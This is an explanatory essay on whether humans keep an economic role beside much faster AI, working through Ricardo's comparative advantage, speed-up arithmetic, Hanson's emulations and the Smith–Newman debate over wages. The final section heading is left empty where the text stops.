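# Trade between fast and slow minds: whether people keep an economic role when AI thinks far faster

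## Why a better producer still gains from trade, and what it means for a mind to be fast

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two producers can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. The English economist David Ricardo published the argument in 1817 to explain trade between countries. People now cite it in debates about artificial intelligence as a reason to expect that humans will still have something to sell when machines outdo them at every task.

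Those machines may far outdo people. At a thousand times human speed, a machine would do a forty-hour week of thinking in under two and a half minutes. People disagree about whether a mind that fast, or the company that owns it, would have any reason to pay a person. Some expect well-paid work for everyone, some expect wages too low to buy food, and some expect people to be so slow that dealing with them costs more than it brings in. Most of those who hold these views accept Ricardo's arithmetic but disagree about whether its assumptions hold when one of the traders is a machine.

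### Smith's tailor and Ricardo's cloth

Adam Smith made an older and simpler case for trade in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776). The tailor buys his shoes from the shoemaker, the shoemaker gets his clothes from the tailor, and the farmer makes neither. A prudent household does not make what it can buy for less, and Smith thought a kingdom should behave the same way. Scots could make very good wine from grapes grown under glass, but it would cost about thirty times as much as importing wine of equal quality. Smith thought it would be absurd to ban foreign wine to encourage the making of Scottish claret, and that the absurdity would be of the same kind, though less glaring, if the extra cost were only one part in three hundred.

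The tailor has to pay for the shoes with something, however. Smith's tradesmen pay with the produce of work in which they have "some advantage over their neighbours". This most naturally means an absolute advantage, or producing more of a good per hour than someone else does. The tailor is better at making coats and the shoemaker is better at making shoes. If the shoemaker were better at both, Smith's example leaves it unclear what the tailor could sell. A person beside a machine that is better at everything is in the same position as that tailor.

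Ricardo's argument, unlike Smith's, covers this case, and it works by comparing ratios. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo supposed that England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth, and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal needs 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine, so it has the absolute advantage in both goods. (Modern retellings often use hours instead of men, which doesn't change the ratios.)

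Whether a better producer gains from trade depends on opportunity cost, which is how much of one good a producer gives up to make a unit of the other. The 100 men who make England's unit of cloth could instead have made 100/120 of a unit of wine, so the opportunity cost of a unit of cloth in England is 0.83 units of wine. The same division gives the other figures.

| | Men for a year, cloth | Men for a year, wine | Wine given up per unit of cloth | Cloth given up per unit of wine |
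|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 1.13 | 0.89 |

England gives up less wine for each unit of cloth than Portugal does, and Portugal gives up less cloth for each unit of wine. Each country therefore has a comparative advantage, meaning a lower opportunity cost in a task, regardless of which country is better at it in absolute terms. The last two columns are reciprocals of each other, so a country with the lower figure in one must have the higher figure in the other. Even a producer that is worse at everything therefore cannot have the higher opportunity cost in everything.

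Suppose the countries swap one unit of cloth for one of wine. England gets wine that would have taken 120 men to make for the labour of 100, saving 20. Portugal gets cloth that would have taken 90 men for the labour of 80, saving 10. Together they need 360 men to make two units of each good, down from 390 without trade. As Eaton and Kortum (2012) remark in *Putting Ricardo to Work*, the example usually appears in the first or second chapter of a textbook on international trade, and most students never see it again.

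The swap need not be one for one. Write *a* and *b* for the labour England needs for cloth and wine, *A* and *B* for the labour Portugal needs, and *p* for the price of cloth in units of wine. Both countries can gain at any price between the two opportunity costs:

a/b ≤ p ≤ A/B, which here is 0.83 ≤ p ≤ 1.13.

The economist Roy Ruffin explains in *David Ricardo's Discovery of Comparative Advantage* (2002) why the price cannot stay outside that range. If cloth fetched less than 0.83, workers in both countries would earn more by making wine. Nobody would make cloth, and its price would rise as long as anybody wanted some.

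Historians still argue over what Ricardo meant by his four numbers. The textbook reading takes them as the labour needed for one unit of each good. *On the Genius Behind David Ricardo's 1817 Formulation of Comparative Advantage* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2018) traces that reading to James Mill in 1821. Ruffin takes them as the labour behind the quantities that the countries actually exchanged, in which case the savings of 20 and 10 follow by subtraction. *The Demystification of David Ricardo's Famous Four Numbers* (Morales Meoqui, 2023) argues that Portugal had no productivity advantage at all, that Ricardo used the same rule as Smith, and that economists wrongly attribute a theory of absolute advantage to Smith. Morales Meoqui has a point about Smith, whose advice to buy whatever costs more to make than to buy does not by itself require anyone to be best at anything. Whichever reading is right,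 the theorem holds for any four numbers whose ratios differ.

The same holds for individuals, who matter more here than countries trading cloth and wine. In a footnote, Ricardo imagined two men who can both make hats and shoes, one of them better by 20 per cent at hats and by a third at shoes. If the worse man can make 15 hats or 15 pairs of shoes in a week, the better man can make 18 hats or 20 pairs. If each splits his week evenly, together they make 16.5 hats and 17.5 pairs. If the worse man makes only hats, and the better man spends a twelfth of his week on hats and the rest on shoes, they make the same 16.5 hats and about 18.3 pairs. The extra shoes come entirely from the gap between 20 per cent and a third, so if the better man were a third better at both, they would gain nothing by specialising.

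### How much each side earns

Ricardo's example has a second half that popular versions tend to drop, which concerns wages. Set the Portuguese wage at 1, as Eaton and Kortum do, and ask what the English can charge. If they want more than nine tenths of the Portuguese wage, their cloth costs more than Portuguese cloth. Their wine was dearer already, so nobody buys anything English. If they accept less than two thirds, both goods are cheaper from England and the Portuguese have no work. With everyone employed, the English wage must lie between the two:

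B/b ≤ English wage ÷ Portuguese wage ≤ A/a, which here is 0.67 to 0.90.

The English find work because their wages are low, and their wages have to be low because they are less productive. By the same reasoning, the worse man in the footnote about hats and shoes earns between three quarters and five sixths of what the better man earns. Where the wage falls within its range depends on what people want to buy and on how many workers each side has. The larger the absolute advantage, the lower the range, so a big enough difference in speed could put it very low.

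The theorem shows that there is a gain from trade, but not how large either side's income is. It shows only that England is better off than it would be if it made its own wine. A person who earned a good living before the machines came could lose most of that income and still do better by trading with them than by refusing to.

A country's gain from trade does not reach everybody in it. The labour economist David Autor (2026) illustrates this with China's rise as an exporter in *Trade and (Local) Labor Markets*, a set of lecture slides for his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He contrasts small gains for the United States as a whole with large differences from place to place. American manufacturing employment fell by 20 per cent between 1999 and 2007, partly because of Chinese imports. This is consistent with Ricardo's argument, which was about gains to countries as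 a whole.

### What the theorem assumes

Four conditions stand behind the result, and the four numbers record none of them.

Ricardo's argument assumes that each party can decline to trade and keep its own resources. England gains compared with making wine at home, so it must be free to do that with its own land and workers. An overlord who owned both countries would set the English to weaving and the Portuguese to making wine for the same reasons Ricardo gave, and he could keep the saved labour of all thirty men for himself. The specialisation would be efficient, but the English might get nothing from it. Ricardo compared trading with a neighbour to leaving the neighbour alone, not to taking what the neighbour has. Whether people's property would be safe beside much faster machines is a separate dispute.

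The example also assumes that each party's labour continues to exist, whatever it earns. England has 220 men at the start and 220 at the end, and the calculation leaves out what they eat. Ruffin noticed this gap. He wrote that every country has a place in world markets, however poor its circumstances, but added in brackets the condition that "the level of real income is one on which people can survive". Leaving this in brackets is reasonable when the theory is about countries, since their people were feeding themselves before trade began. For people who must buy their food with what they earn working alongside a machine, whether they can earn enough to survive is a good part of the question.

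The argument assumes that labour does not move between the parties. Ricardo stressed this. By Ruffin's count, 485 of the 973 words Ricardo wrote on comparative advantage concern the difficulty of moving capital and labour across borders. Ricardo conceded that if both could move freely, capitalists in England and consumers in both countries would be better off with all the wine and cloth made in Portugal. Ruffin thinks this assumption was the hard part of the discovery. Robert Torrens had seen in 1815 that a country might import corn that it could grow better itself, but Ruffin denies him the credit, partly because he left the assumption out.

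The condition holds only partly for people and machines. An hour of a person's labour cannot become an hour of a machine's, but capital and electricity can go to either. In that respect, people and machines are less like England and Portugal than like Ricardo's London and Yorkshire, between which capital moves as soon as profits differ. Mobile capital alone does not refute the theorem. Ruffin reports that Ricardo's basic insight still holds in models that the economists Murray Kemp and Ronald Jones built in the 1960s, in which capital crosses borders and labour does not. He adds his proviso about survival here, which is reasonable because workers whose tools have gone elsewhere produce less.

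Finally, trading must cost little. Eaton and Kortum show how easily a cost can end trade. Suppose the English wage is 0.8 of the Portuguese wage, so that a unit of cloth costs 80 to make in England and 90 in Portugal. If salt water ruins a third of every cargo, an English merchant has to ship one and a half units to deliver one. The delivered price rises to 120, and the Portuguese go back to weaving their own cloth, even though England's comparative advantage in cloth hasn't changed. When Autor adds such costs to a model with many goods, each country makes a middle band of goods for itself, and the two trade only the goods in which their productivity differs most. Trade between a person and a machine also takes time and effort, because somebody has to explain the task, check the result and wait for it.

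### What "faster" can mean

A mind can be fast by having the same thoughts in less time. A translation system that renders a page exactly as well as a human translator, in a thousandth of the time, is faster only in this sense. People also call a system fast when its thoughts are better, so that it sees at once what a person would never see, even with unlimited time. A company that runs ten thousand copies of a system at once can do a clerk's yearly work in about twelve minutes if the work can be divided among them, although no single copy thinks faster than the clerk.

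In Ricardo's table, some differences in quality are just differences in output. A system whose contracts never need redrafting, for example, produces more usable contracts in an hour. Others determine whether a producer can make something at all. If no number of Englishmen could make wine, England's entry for wine would be blank, and it would have to buy wine or go without, though it could still sell cloth.

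Extra copies add workers to Portugal without changing any number in the table. In the model that Eaton and Kortum describe, a country with a larger share of the world's labour may have to accept a lower wage, because to keep everyone employed it must sell more of its usual goods or start making goods that other countries made. More copies would therefore tend to make an hour of the machine's work cheaper relative to an hour of a person's, within the limits that the ratios set. Both could still become very cheap relative to food.

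The same chips can run one mind very fast or many minds slowly. For work that splits into independent pieces, the choice makes little difference. In a long proof or a negotiation, each step has to wait for the one before it, so one fast mind finishes sooner than many slow ones. The fast mind also loses more thinking time when it has to wait an hour for a person to reply.

From here on, "speed" means doing the same work in less time. It is measured by the speed-up, which is the amount of a task a machine does in an hour divided by the amount a person does in an hour. A machine's hour is an hour of the hardware that runs it, including any robot body the task needs. By this measure, Ricardo's Portuguese have a speed-up over the English of 1.5 in wine and about 1.1 in cloth.

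## How a difference in speed changes the ratios

Portugal gains from trade only because its speed advantage over England differs between wine and cloth. If Portugal were a thousand times as fast as England at both, neither country would gain anything by specialising.

The algebra is short. Suppose that in an hour a person can do *x* analyses or *y* care visits, and that a machine has a speed-up of *S* in analysis and *s* in care visits. The machine can then do *Sx* analyses or *sy* visits in an hour. Counted in analyses, the opportunity cost of a visit is

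for the person: x/y

for the machine: Sx/sy = (S/s) × (x/y).

The machine's opportunity cost is the person's multiplied by the ratio of the two speed-ups. If the speed-up is uniform, *S* and *s* cancel, and the two opportunity costs are equal whether the machine is twice as fast as the person or a million times as fast. If it is uneven, the opportunity costs differ by the same factor as the speed-ups, and the person has the comparative advantage in the task where the machine's speed-up is smaller. With more than two tasks, the person should look for work where the machine's speed-up is smallest.

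### Analyses and care visits

Suppose a person can do either one analysis, such as checking a contract, or one care visit, such as helping an old man wash and eat, in an hour. A machine can do 1,000 analyses or 2 visits in the same time, so it is faster at both. The last row of the table shows a different machine that is 1,000 times faster than the person at everything.

| | Analyses in an hour | Visits in an hour | Analyses given up per visit |
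|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine with an uneven speed-up | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |
| Machine with a uniform speed-up | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

With the uneven machine, any exchange rate between 1 and 500 analyses per visit benefits both sides. Suppose the person spends an hour on a visit and receives 100 analyses in return, which would have taken 100 hours to do alone. The machine produces those analyses in six minutes. Making the visit itself would have taken the machine thirty minutes, enough time for 500 analyses. The person therefore gains 99 analyses and the machine's owner gains 400.

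Those 499 extra analyses come from reassigning the work. The person gives up one analysis to make the visit, and the machine does 500 more in the half-hour it no longer spends on care. A different price would change how the person and the machine's owner split the 499, but not the total. If many people offer visits and few owners want them, the price could be close to one analysis per visit.

The gain from trade disappears with the uniform machine. A visit now takes up 3.6 seconds of machine time, in which the machine could have done one analysis, so the owner will give at most one analysis for it. The person could have done that analysis in the hour the visit took. The two can still swap one visit for one analysis, but neither has a reason to.

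A faster machine can help or hurt the person, depending on which task it speeds up. If the uneven machine goes from 1,000 analyses an hour to 10,000, each visit takes it as long as 5,000 analyses, and the person can ask for more analyses in return for a visit. If it instead goes from 2 visits an hour to 20, each visit takes as long as only 50 analyses, and its owner would no longer trade 100 for one. If it becomes ten times faster at both, the range stays at 1 to 500 analyses per visit, but each visit by a person frees three minutes of machine time instead of thirty. The person's earnings in money then depend on the rental price of those three minutes.

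### What faster thinking cannot hurry

A machine could have a speed-up of 1,000 in analysis and only 2 in care, even if it isn't clumsy, because much of a care visit takes the same time however fast the carer thinks. Water takes time to warm, and a man of eighty-five needs time to chew.

Let *w* be the share of the person's hour in which something other than thought sets the pace, and let *k* be how many times faster the machine thinks. If the machine can hurry only the thinking, then

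speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k).

For a visit in which *w* is one half, the speed-up is 2.00, to two decimal places, whether the machine thinks 1,000 times faster or a million times faster. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a whole program gains when they speed up one part. For an analysis that is all thought, *w* is zero and the speed-up equals *k*.

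A mind that does all its thinking faster therefore speeds up more at some tasks than at others, and this gap widens the faster it thinks. If the machine thought at a million times human speed, its owner would give up about 500,000 analyses for each visit. On this reasoning, the slow party's comparative advantage grows as the fast party speeds up.

The weak point is that *w* describes one way of doing the job, and there may be others. A robot with quicker hands could shorten the washing, and a delivery of hot soup would remove the need to cook, but the chewing would still take as long. People's advantage is safest where the pace depends on the person they are helping, and much less safe where it depends on a tool or method that somebody could replace.

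### How uneven the speed-up was in late 2026

Calculation is where machines have gained most. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. In one of them, concerning a stretched-out relative of a black hole, a physicist who had worked on the original research took about a day to adapt the earlier calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days before AI agents existed. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and to programming tools, got 98 per cent of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. (Physicists also have to build theories and decide which questions to ask, and the test covers neither.)

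The three-dollar figure is a price, but *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) gives measured times for more ordinary work. It compares AI agents with people on the same computer tasks. Where both succeeded, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task, roughly eight times what a research calculation cost with GPT-6 Astra a year later.

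Counting only the agents' successes overstates their advantage, since somebody has to find the failures and redo the work. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's study of models on professional tasks, accounts for this by assuming that an expert tries the model, reviews the result, tries again if necessary, and does the job by hand if no result is satisfactory. The study found that models could still save the expert time and money. But a faster model doesn't shorten the expert's reviewing or redoing, so the saving has a limit. Suppose that a review takes a tenth as long as the job, and that the model gets one attempt and fails a third of the time. Even if the model answers instantly, the average job takes 43 per cent of the expert's usual time, a speed-up of about 2.3.

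An AI's speed advantage can be uneven even within a single project. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated an experiment in which two teams of Anthropic employees had tried to connect to a robot dog and program it. Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the faster team at everything the teams had completed. According to the news site InternetUA (*Claude перевершив людей у керуванні робопсом*, 2026), the model was 18 times faster than the team helped by an older Claude and 37 times faster than the team without a chatbot. But the model then failed to nudge a ball gently to a chosen spot. None of the employees was a roboticist, so the model's lead over a specialist would presumably be smaller.

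Other tests of physical skill show the same pattern. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and was then tested on ten new scenes. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But in 90 episodes of loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

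Real robots are slower still, at least on hard tasks. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), a report from a company that ranks robot-control systems, the top language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use. A single attempt would therefore take about three minutes and cost about $12, so most of the time and money goes to failed attempts.

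These prices allow a rough estimate of how far apart the opportunity costs are. One hard robot task costs $115 when a machine does it, which would buy 38 physics calculations at $3 each. Suppose a person also needs half an hour for the task, an assumption that favors the machine. A physicist who needs an eight-hour day for one calculation gives up a sixteenth of a calculation to do the task. The machine's opportunity cost is then about 600 times the physicist's, close to the factor of 500 in the example. The estimate is crude because it compares different models and leaves out the cost of the robot. It also assumes the person can do the physics. People who can't, like the Englishmen who could not make wine, give up no calculations when they do the physical work, and they can still sell that work.

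The reason for the gap matters as much as its size. In the care visit, thinking was fast and the delay came from the physical world, but the robots of 2026 are often delayed by their own thinking. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes in *Robot-Use Agents* that language models leave long delays between commands, partly because they think slowly and partly because of the internet connection. He suspects that these limits can be overcome. If people have an advantage only because a machine controls its hands slowly or clumsily, they will lose it once somebody improves the control.

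AI models are quickly getting better at controlling robots. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that the average success rate rose from 19.6 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

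Playground projects that if the pace since September 2026 holds for another year, the best system will finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, at about $12 each. If a calculation still cost $3, a task would cost as much as four calculations, and the factor of 600 would fall to about 64. At the slower pace of the past two years, the system would finish about a quarter of the tasks, and the factor would fall only to about 240.

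### Hanson's account of speed as something to buy

This report has so far taken the machine's speed as given, but the economist Robin Hanson treats it as something a buyer chooses and pays for. His book *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy of brain emulations, or "ems". Each em is a computer model of a particular human brain, close enough to the original to have the same habits and skills. Ems can run at different speeds, and one that runs at 1,000 times human speed is called a kilo-em.

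Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times human speed. If hardware for an em at human speed rents for *r* an hour, hardware for an em at *k* times human speed rents for about *kr* an hour. The faster em does *k* hours' worth of thinking in that hour, so an hour's worth of thought costs about *r* at any speed in this range. Proportional cost is plausible because many processes in a brain run at the same time. An engineer can therefore speed up an em by dividing its brain among more processors, until the time that signals take to cross the hardware becomes a limit.

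If thought costs the same at every speed, an employer will pay for a fast mind only where finishing the thinking sooner is worth something. In Hanson's account, managers and programmers run fast. A fast manager can track more tasks and subordinates, while a slow em can do fewer tasks better. Fast ems also suit very large programs, and a small team might spend its whole subjective life on one. Retired ems run slowly because a slow life costs very little per calendar year.

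Physical work favours slower ems. Hanson estimates that an em can comfortably control a body whose height is inversely proportional to its speed, so a kilo-em's body would be about a millimetre tall. A kilo-em controlling a human-sized body would spend most of its expensive time waiting for an arm to move.

He nevertheless takes 1,000 times human speed to be typical of working ems, and his account suggests why most would not run much slower or faster. He expects the em economy to double in size every few weeks, so a much slower em's job would change before its career was over. (At 1,000 times human speed, a forty-year career takes about two weeks.) A much faster em would notice delays when communicating across its own city. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back, which an em at 1,000 times human speed experiences as a tenth of a second, about as long as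 a human reaction. Ems at this speed would notice a lag in a shared virtual room if they were more than 15 kilometres apart.

Hanson also expects speeds to cluster, with each cluster about eight times as fast as the one below. Two decades earlier, in *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) had pointed out that the first emulations would work mostly with ordinary people and with physical processes that run at a human pace, so great speed might not repay the cost of the hardware. As their numbers grew, whole communities could save money by settling on a faster speed. A worker slightly faster than the rest of such a community would pay for extra speed only to wait for the others, who would themselves have to wait for anyone slightly slower. Ordinary people, who cannot change speed, would be about a thousand times slower than a typical working emulation. Whether dealing with them would still be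 worth the delay is a separate dispute.

Hanson argues that speed adds little to growth, and he lists the contrary belief among his "growth myths". If thought costs the same at every speed, a budget buys the same amount of thinking whether it pays for one kilo-em or a thousand ems at human speed. He does expect the em economy to grow enormously faster than today's, mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make other equipment. One objection is that where each discovery depends on the one before, a thousand slow researchers cannot replace one fast one, so speed should bring discoveries sooner. Hanson answers that growth among ems would come more from adding hardware and less from innovation than it does today. This answer only partly meets the objection, and it is less convincing for an economy where invention still matters a great deal.

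Putting a price on speed also raises a difficulty for the care-visit example. Nobody would use a mind running at 1,000 times human speed to wait while an old man eats. The same hardware could run 1,000 minds at human speed and make about 1,000 visits in an hour, if it had 1,000 robot bodies. Counting only the thinking hardware, the speed-up would then be uniform again and there would be no gain from trade. The machine's visits stay expensive because each visit in progress needs its own robot body. The example's figure of two visits an hour is therefore best read as including the bodies as well as the chips, so that the chips and robot body used for one visit together cost as much as the machine time for 500 analyses. If robot bodies became cheap compared with chips, a visit would cost the equivalent of fewer analyses, even if it took just as long.

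Ems are also close to the uniform case because a faster copy of a human mind has much the same relative strengths as the original. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with a research group at MIT, Hanson says that ems would be "very close substitutes" for people because they are so similar to them. If ems were much better at some jobs, they would probably be better at nearly all, and he expects all humans to have to retire. In his view, people and machines are more likely to each have jobs they do better if the machines are very unlike people. Hanson is talking about who is better at a job, which is absolute advantage, but the contrast also applies to ratios, since a machine of a different design can have very different relative strengths from a person.

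Hanson thought in 2016 that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities. Instead, language models reached research physics before anyone had emulated a human brain. Their strengths are very different from a person's. GPT-6 Astra does calculations that very few people can do, but it can't load a washing machine, which almost anybody can. By Hanson's reasoning, this difference leaves people with more to sell than they would have if they were competing with ems.

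Hanson's rule that a fast thought costs no more than a slow one holds less well for language models than for the ems he imagined. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and for each piece the chips have to read through the model's stored parameters. An operator who serves many users at once can spread the cost of each reading among them. To answer one user faster, the operator has to serve fewer at a time, so the same answer costs more. Adding chips speeds up the answer only up to a point, because the model can't start each piece until it has finished the one before.

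Perhaps the most important difference is that developers can retrain a language model, whereas Hanson assumed that nobody would understand ems well enough to make more than small changes to them. If the models are bad at laundry, a company can try to make them better at it. Playground believes that developers have already been training models specifically for robots, because GPT-6.2 Astra scores much higher at controlling robots than its programming skill would predict, though it concedes that its public results cannot settle the matter. Anthropic's researchers, according to InternetUA, describe their own model's progress with the robot dog as a by-product of making language models larger and more generally capable. On either explanation, the low speed-ups of 2026 are a poor guide to which tasks will have low ones in a few years, except where the person being helped sets the pace.

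## The case that scarce machine time keeps people in good jobs

The economics writer Noah Smith takes the most hopeful position. He accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024. He made this case in March 2024 in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he reposted on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026 with a new introduction that shifts the emphasis.

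His reason is that computing power is limited at any moment, however cheap it becomes. Its owners will use it where it is most valuable, and people will do the remaining work.

### When the better worker costs too much

Smith starts with a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary, an example he traces through Gregory Mankiw's economics textbook to Paul Samuelson. The investor hires the secretary anyway, because typing would take time he could spend making deals. The arrangement works because there is only one of him, and if he could copy himself for less than the secretary's salary, the secretary would lose the job.

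Smith calls this kind of limit, which holds back one producer but not the other, a producer-specific constraint. The investor is limited by time, and Smith argues that AI is limited by computing power.

He illustrates this with a doctor. Suppose that a unit of computing power (he calls it a gigaflop, but the size doesn't matter) produces $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The same unit could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so using it as a doctor loses $1,000. The human should therefore see the patient, even though the machine is five times better at it.

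| | As a doctor | As an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of computing power | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| One hour of the human doctor | $200 | no figure given |

Smith leaves the last cell empty, saying only that anything else the doctor did with her hour would be much less valuable. His conclusion holds only if her hour as an engineer is worth less than $400. The machine gives up $2 of engineering for each $1 of doctoring, and doctoring is her comparative advantage only if she gives up less than that. If her hour as an engineer were worth $500, the machine would be five times better than her at medicine but only four times better at engineering, so she should be the engineer and the machine should be the doctor.

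Most doctors would make poor electrical engineers, so the condition is easy to meet here. It matters more for Smith's prediction that people will keep doing the jobs of 2024, because the task at which a person is least disadvantaged compared with a machine may not be the one they trained for.

If the doctor's hour as an engineer were worth exactly $400, the machine would be five times better than her at both jobs, as in the uniform speed-up. She would then have no comparative advantage, contrary to Smith's claim that everyone "always has a comparative advantage at something". She would still find work, because with every unit of computing power busy, five hours of her time would add as much as one more unit. The scarcity of machine time therefore supports Smith's conclusion more than the difference in ratios does.

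### Why computing power counts and energy does not

Human brains and muscles use no computing power, so a shortage of it limits AI but not people. But both need energy. Smith warns that if AI becomes valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people cannot afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. He points to the Colorado River, where agribusiness takes most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

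The distinction holds only if chips are hard to make. If a company could get more computing power just by using more energy, AI would be limited by a resource that people also need to live, and Smith accepts that it could then make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He doubts that chip-making will ever be that simple, citing Rock's Law, the rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so he concludes that something other than energy must be limiting chip production.

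Rising factory costs don't necessarily mean that computing power will stay scarce. A factory that costs twice as much may produce far more than twice the computing power, which would make computing power cheaper. Smith also assumes an AI that is better than people at everything, including designing chips and building factories. Such an AI could work on the bottlenecks that are supposed to keep it scarce.

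### Whether plenty would make machine time cheap

Several readers told Smith that computing would become so abundant that his argument wouldn't matter. He replied in the comments on Noahpinion that no amount of abundance, even "a thousand trillion trillion quadrillion orders of magnitude" of it, could make comparative advantage disappear. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more on the things AI does best. That spending raises the price of AI's best uses, so its owners give up more by diverting it to lesser ones. By this reasoning, that opportunity cost rises without limit as AI produces more value.

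Smith is right that machine time will always have some opportunity cost, because a chip doing one task can't do another at the same time. But that cost may not stay high enough to support a good wage. In the discussion of *On comparative advantage and AGI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the poster grants that comparative advantage practically always applies in theory but replies that wages can still fall to zero.

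If "five times better" in Smith's example means five times faster, an hour of the doctor's work saves a fifth of a unit of computing power. While a unit earns $2,000 in engineering, that fifth costs $400, so no machine can undercut her $200 fee. If computing power becomes so plentiful that a unit earns only $2 in engineering and $1 in doctoring, using it for doctoring still means giving up $2 of engineering for each $1 of doctoring, so her comparative advantage is unchanged. But a fifth of a unit now costs 40 cents, and nobody will pay her more than that for an hour.

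Smith expects demand to prevent such a fall, but demand for machine time could grow enormously while its hourly price dropped. If total spending on machine time rose a hundredfold and the supply rose ten-thousandfold, each hour would earn a hundredth as much as before. According to an essay Econlib published in May 2026, wages will sink if computing becomes cheap enough, but it is reassuring that total demand may rise faster than unit costs fall. Total spending would then rise, but each hour of machine time would still be cheaper, a difference the essay doesn't address.

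One of Smith's readers described how the price of machine time might fall. Suppose an AI costs a cent an hour to run and can earn $1,000 an hour trading stocks. Owners will start up more traders, but the billionth will not earn $1,000, because nobody can take a trillion dollars an hour out of the stock market. Once another trader would earn less than $100 an hour, owners start up doctors instead, and they keep going until another doctor would earn only a cent. A person could then compete only by charging less than a cent an hour. The reader ignores Smith's point that people in a richer world find new things for AI to do. New uses would delay the fall, but as long as owners can add machine time at a cent an hour, they have a reason to do so until an hour earns about a cent. Smith's argument therefore holds only if something stops owners from adding more machine time.

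Rich customers alone would not keep people in well-paid jobs. Smith writes that if output per head reached $10 million a year, people would happily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. But few people would pay $300 for a haircut if an equally good one cost $3 next door, unless they particularly wanted a human barber, which is a separate argument. A barber could keep charging $300 only if the machine time needed to replace the barber also cost about $300.

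The blogger Kevin Drum made a related objection in 2024, quoted in Angry Bear's *Will AI take all the jobs?* (2024). He doubted that everyone would keep working just because the last 0.01 per cent of computing power had a slightly better use. Drum's percentage is only an illustration, but it can be combined with Smith's $10 million. If 0.01 per cent of all computing power could do everything that people do, people's work frees only that much for other uses. Even if this slice were as productive as the average, it would add about $1,000 a year per head. If replacing people took 1 per cent, the figure would be $100,000. The good wages Smith expects therefore require human work to remain a noticeable fraction of what machines could do, and that fraction shrinks as owners add machines.

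Smith nearly concedes this point in an update to his post, which describes a model by the economists Korinek and Suh. In the model, wages collapse suddenly when machines take over the last task that only people could do. Smith stresses that the collapse is not complete, because comparative advantage still matters. But a large partial collapse is hard to reconcile with plentiful, high-paying jobs.

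### Newman's objections

Within days of the original post, the blogger Steve Newman published a reply, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. He accepted the theory but argued that it rests on simplifying assumptions that have been fairly safe so far and would fail in a world full of highly capable AI.

One of these is about quality. Newman would not want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate. A reader answered that the human would be much cheaper, since the AI would be busy with more valuable research. That answer works better when the human is only slower than when the human is worse. Suppose the machine's appointment in Smith's example is worth $1,000 because it is better, and the patient needs only one. At $2,000 a unit, the machine costs more than the appointment is worth, so the human doctor keeps her patient. If the price falls to $900, the machine leaves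 the patient $100 better off, and she has to halve her $200 fee to compete. At $800 she would have to work for nothing, whereas a doctor who did equally good work at a fifth of the speed could still charge $160 for the same amount of time.

Most jobs require materials or equipment as well as labour, and Newman doubts that anyone would give valuable ones to a person when an AI could produce more with them. His example is a delivery van. Suppose a person can deliver 50 parcels a day with the van and a machine can deliver 200, at a dollar each. If a day of machine time costs $80, the machine's owner can pay up to $120 a day for the van. The person brings in only $50, so could not outbid the machine's owner even by working for nothing. Ricardo's table leaves out this problem because it counts only labour. People could still do work that needs little equipment, but that narrows the choice of jobs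 considerably.

Newman adds that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it takes to explain it to a person. He also expects the tasks left to people to change faster than people can retrain. Smith shares this last worry, and imagines AI taking over medicine, then handing it back to people a decade later because better uses for AI have made it too expensive for treating patients, by which time the medical schools would have withered.

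Newman's most serious objection is that comparative advantage does not guarantee people the resources they need to live. Smith had written that governments would probably not let AI's owners price everyone else out of energy. Newman replied that this was no longer an argument from comparative advantage. If AI can make better use of the land, energy and materials that people need, people depend on political protection for access to them. In the comments on Second Thoughts, which also carries his piece, Newman wrote that without such protection a person could not earn enough to cover food and housing.

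### What Newman and Smith agreed on

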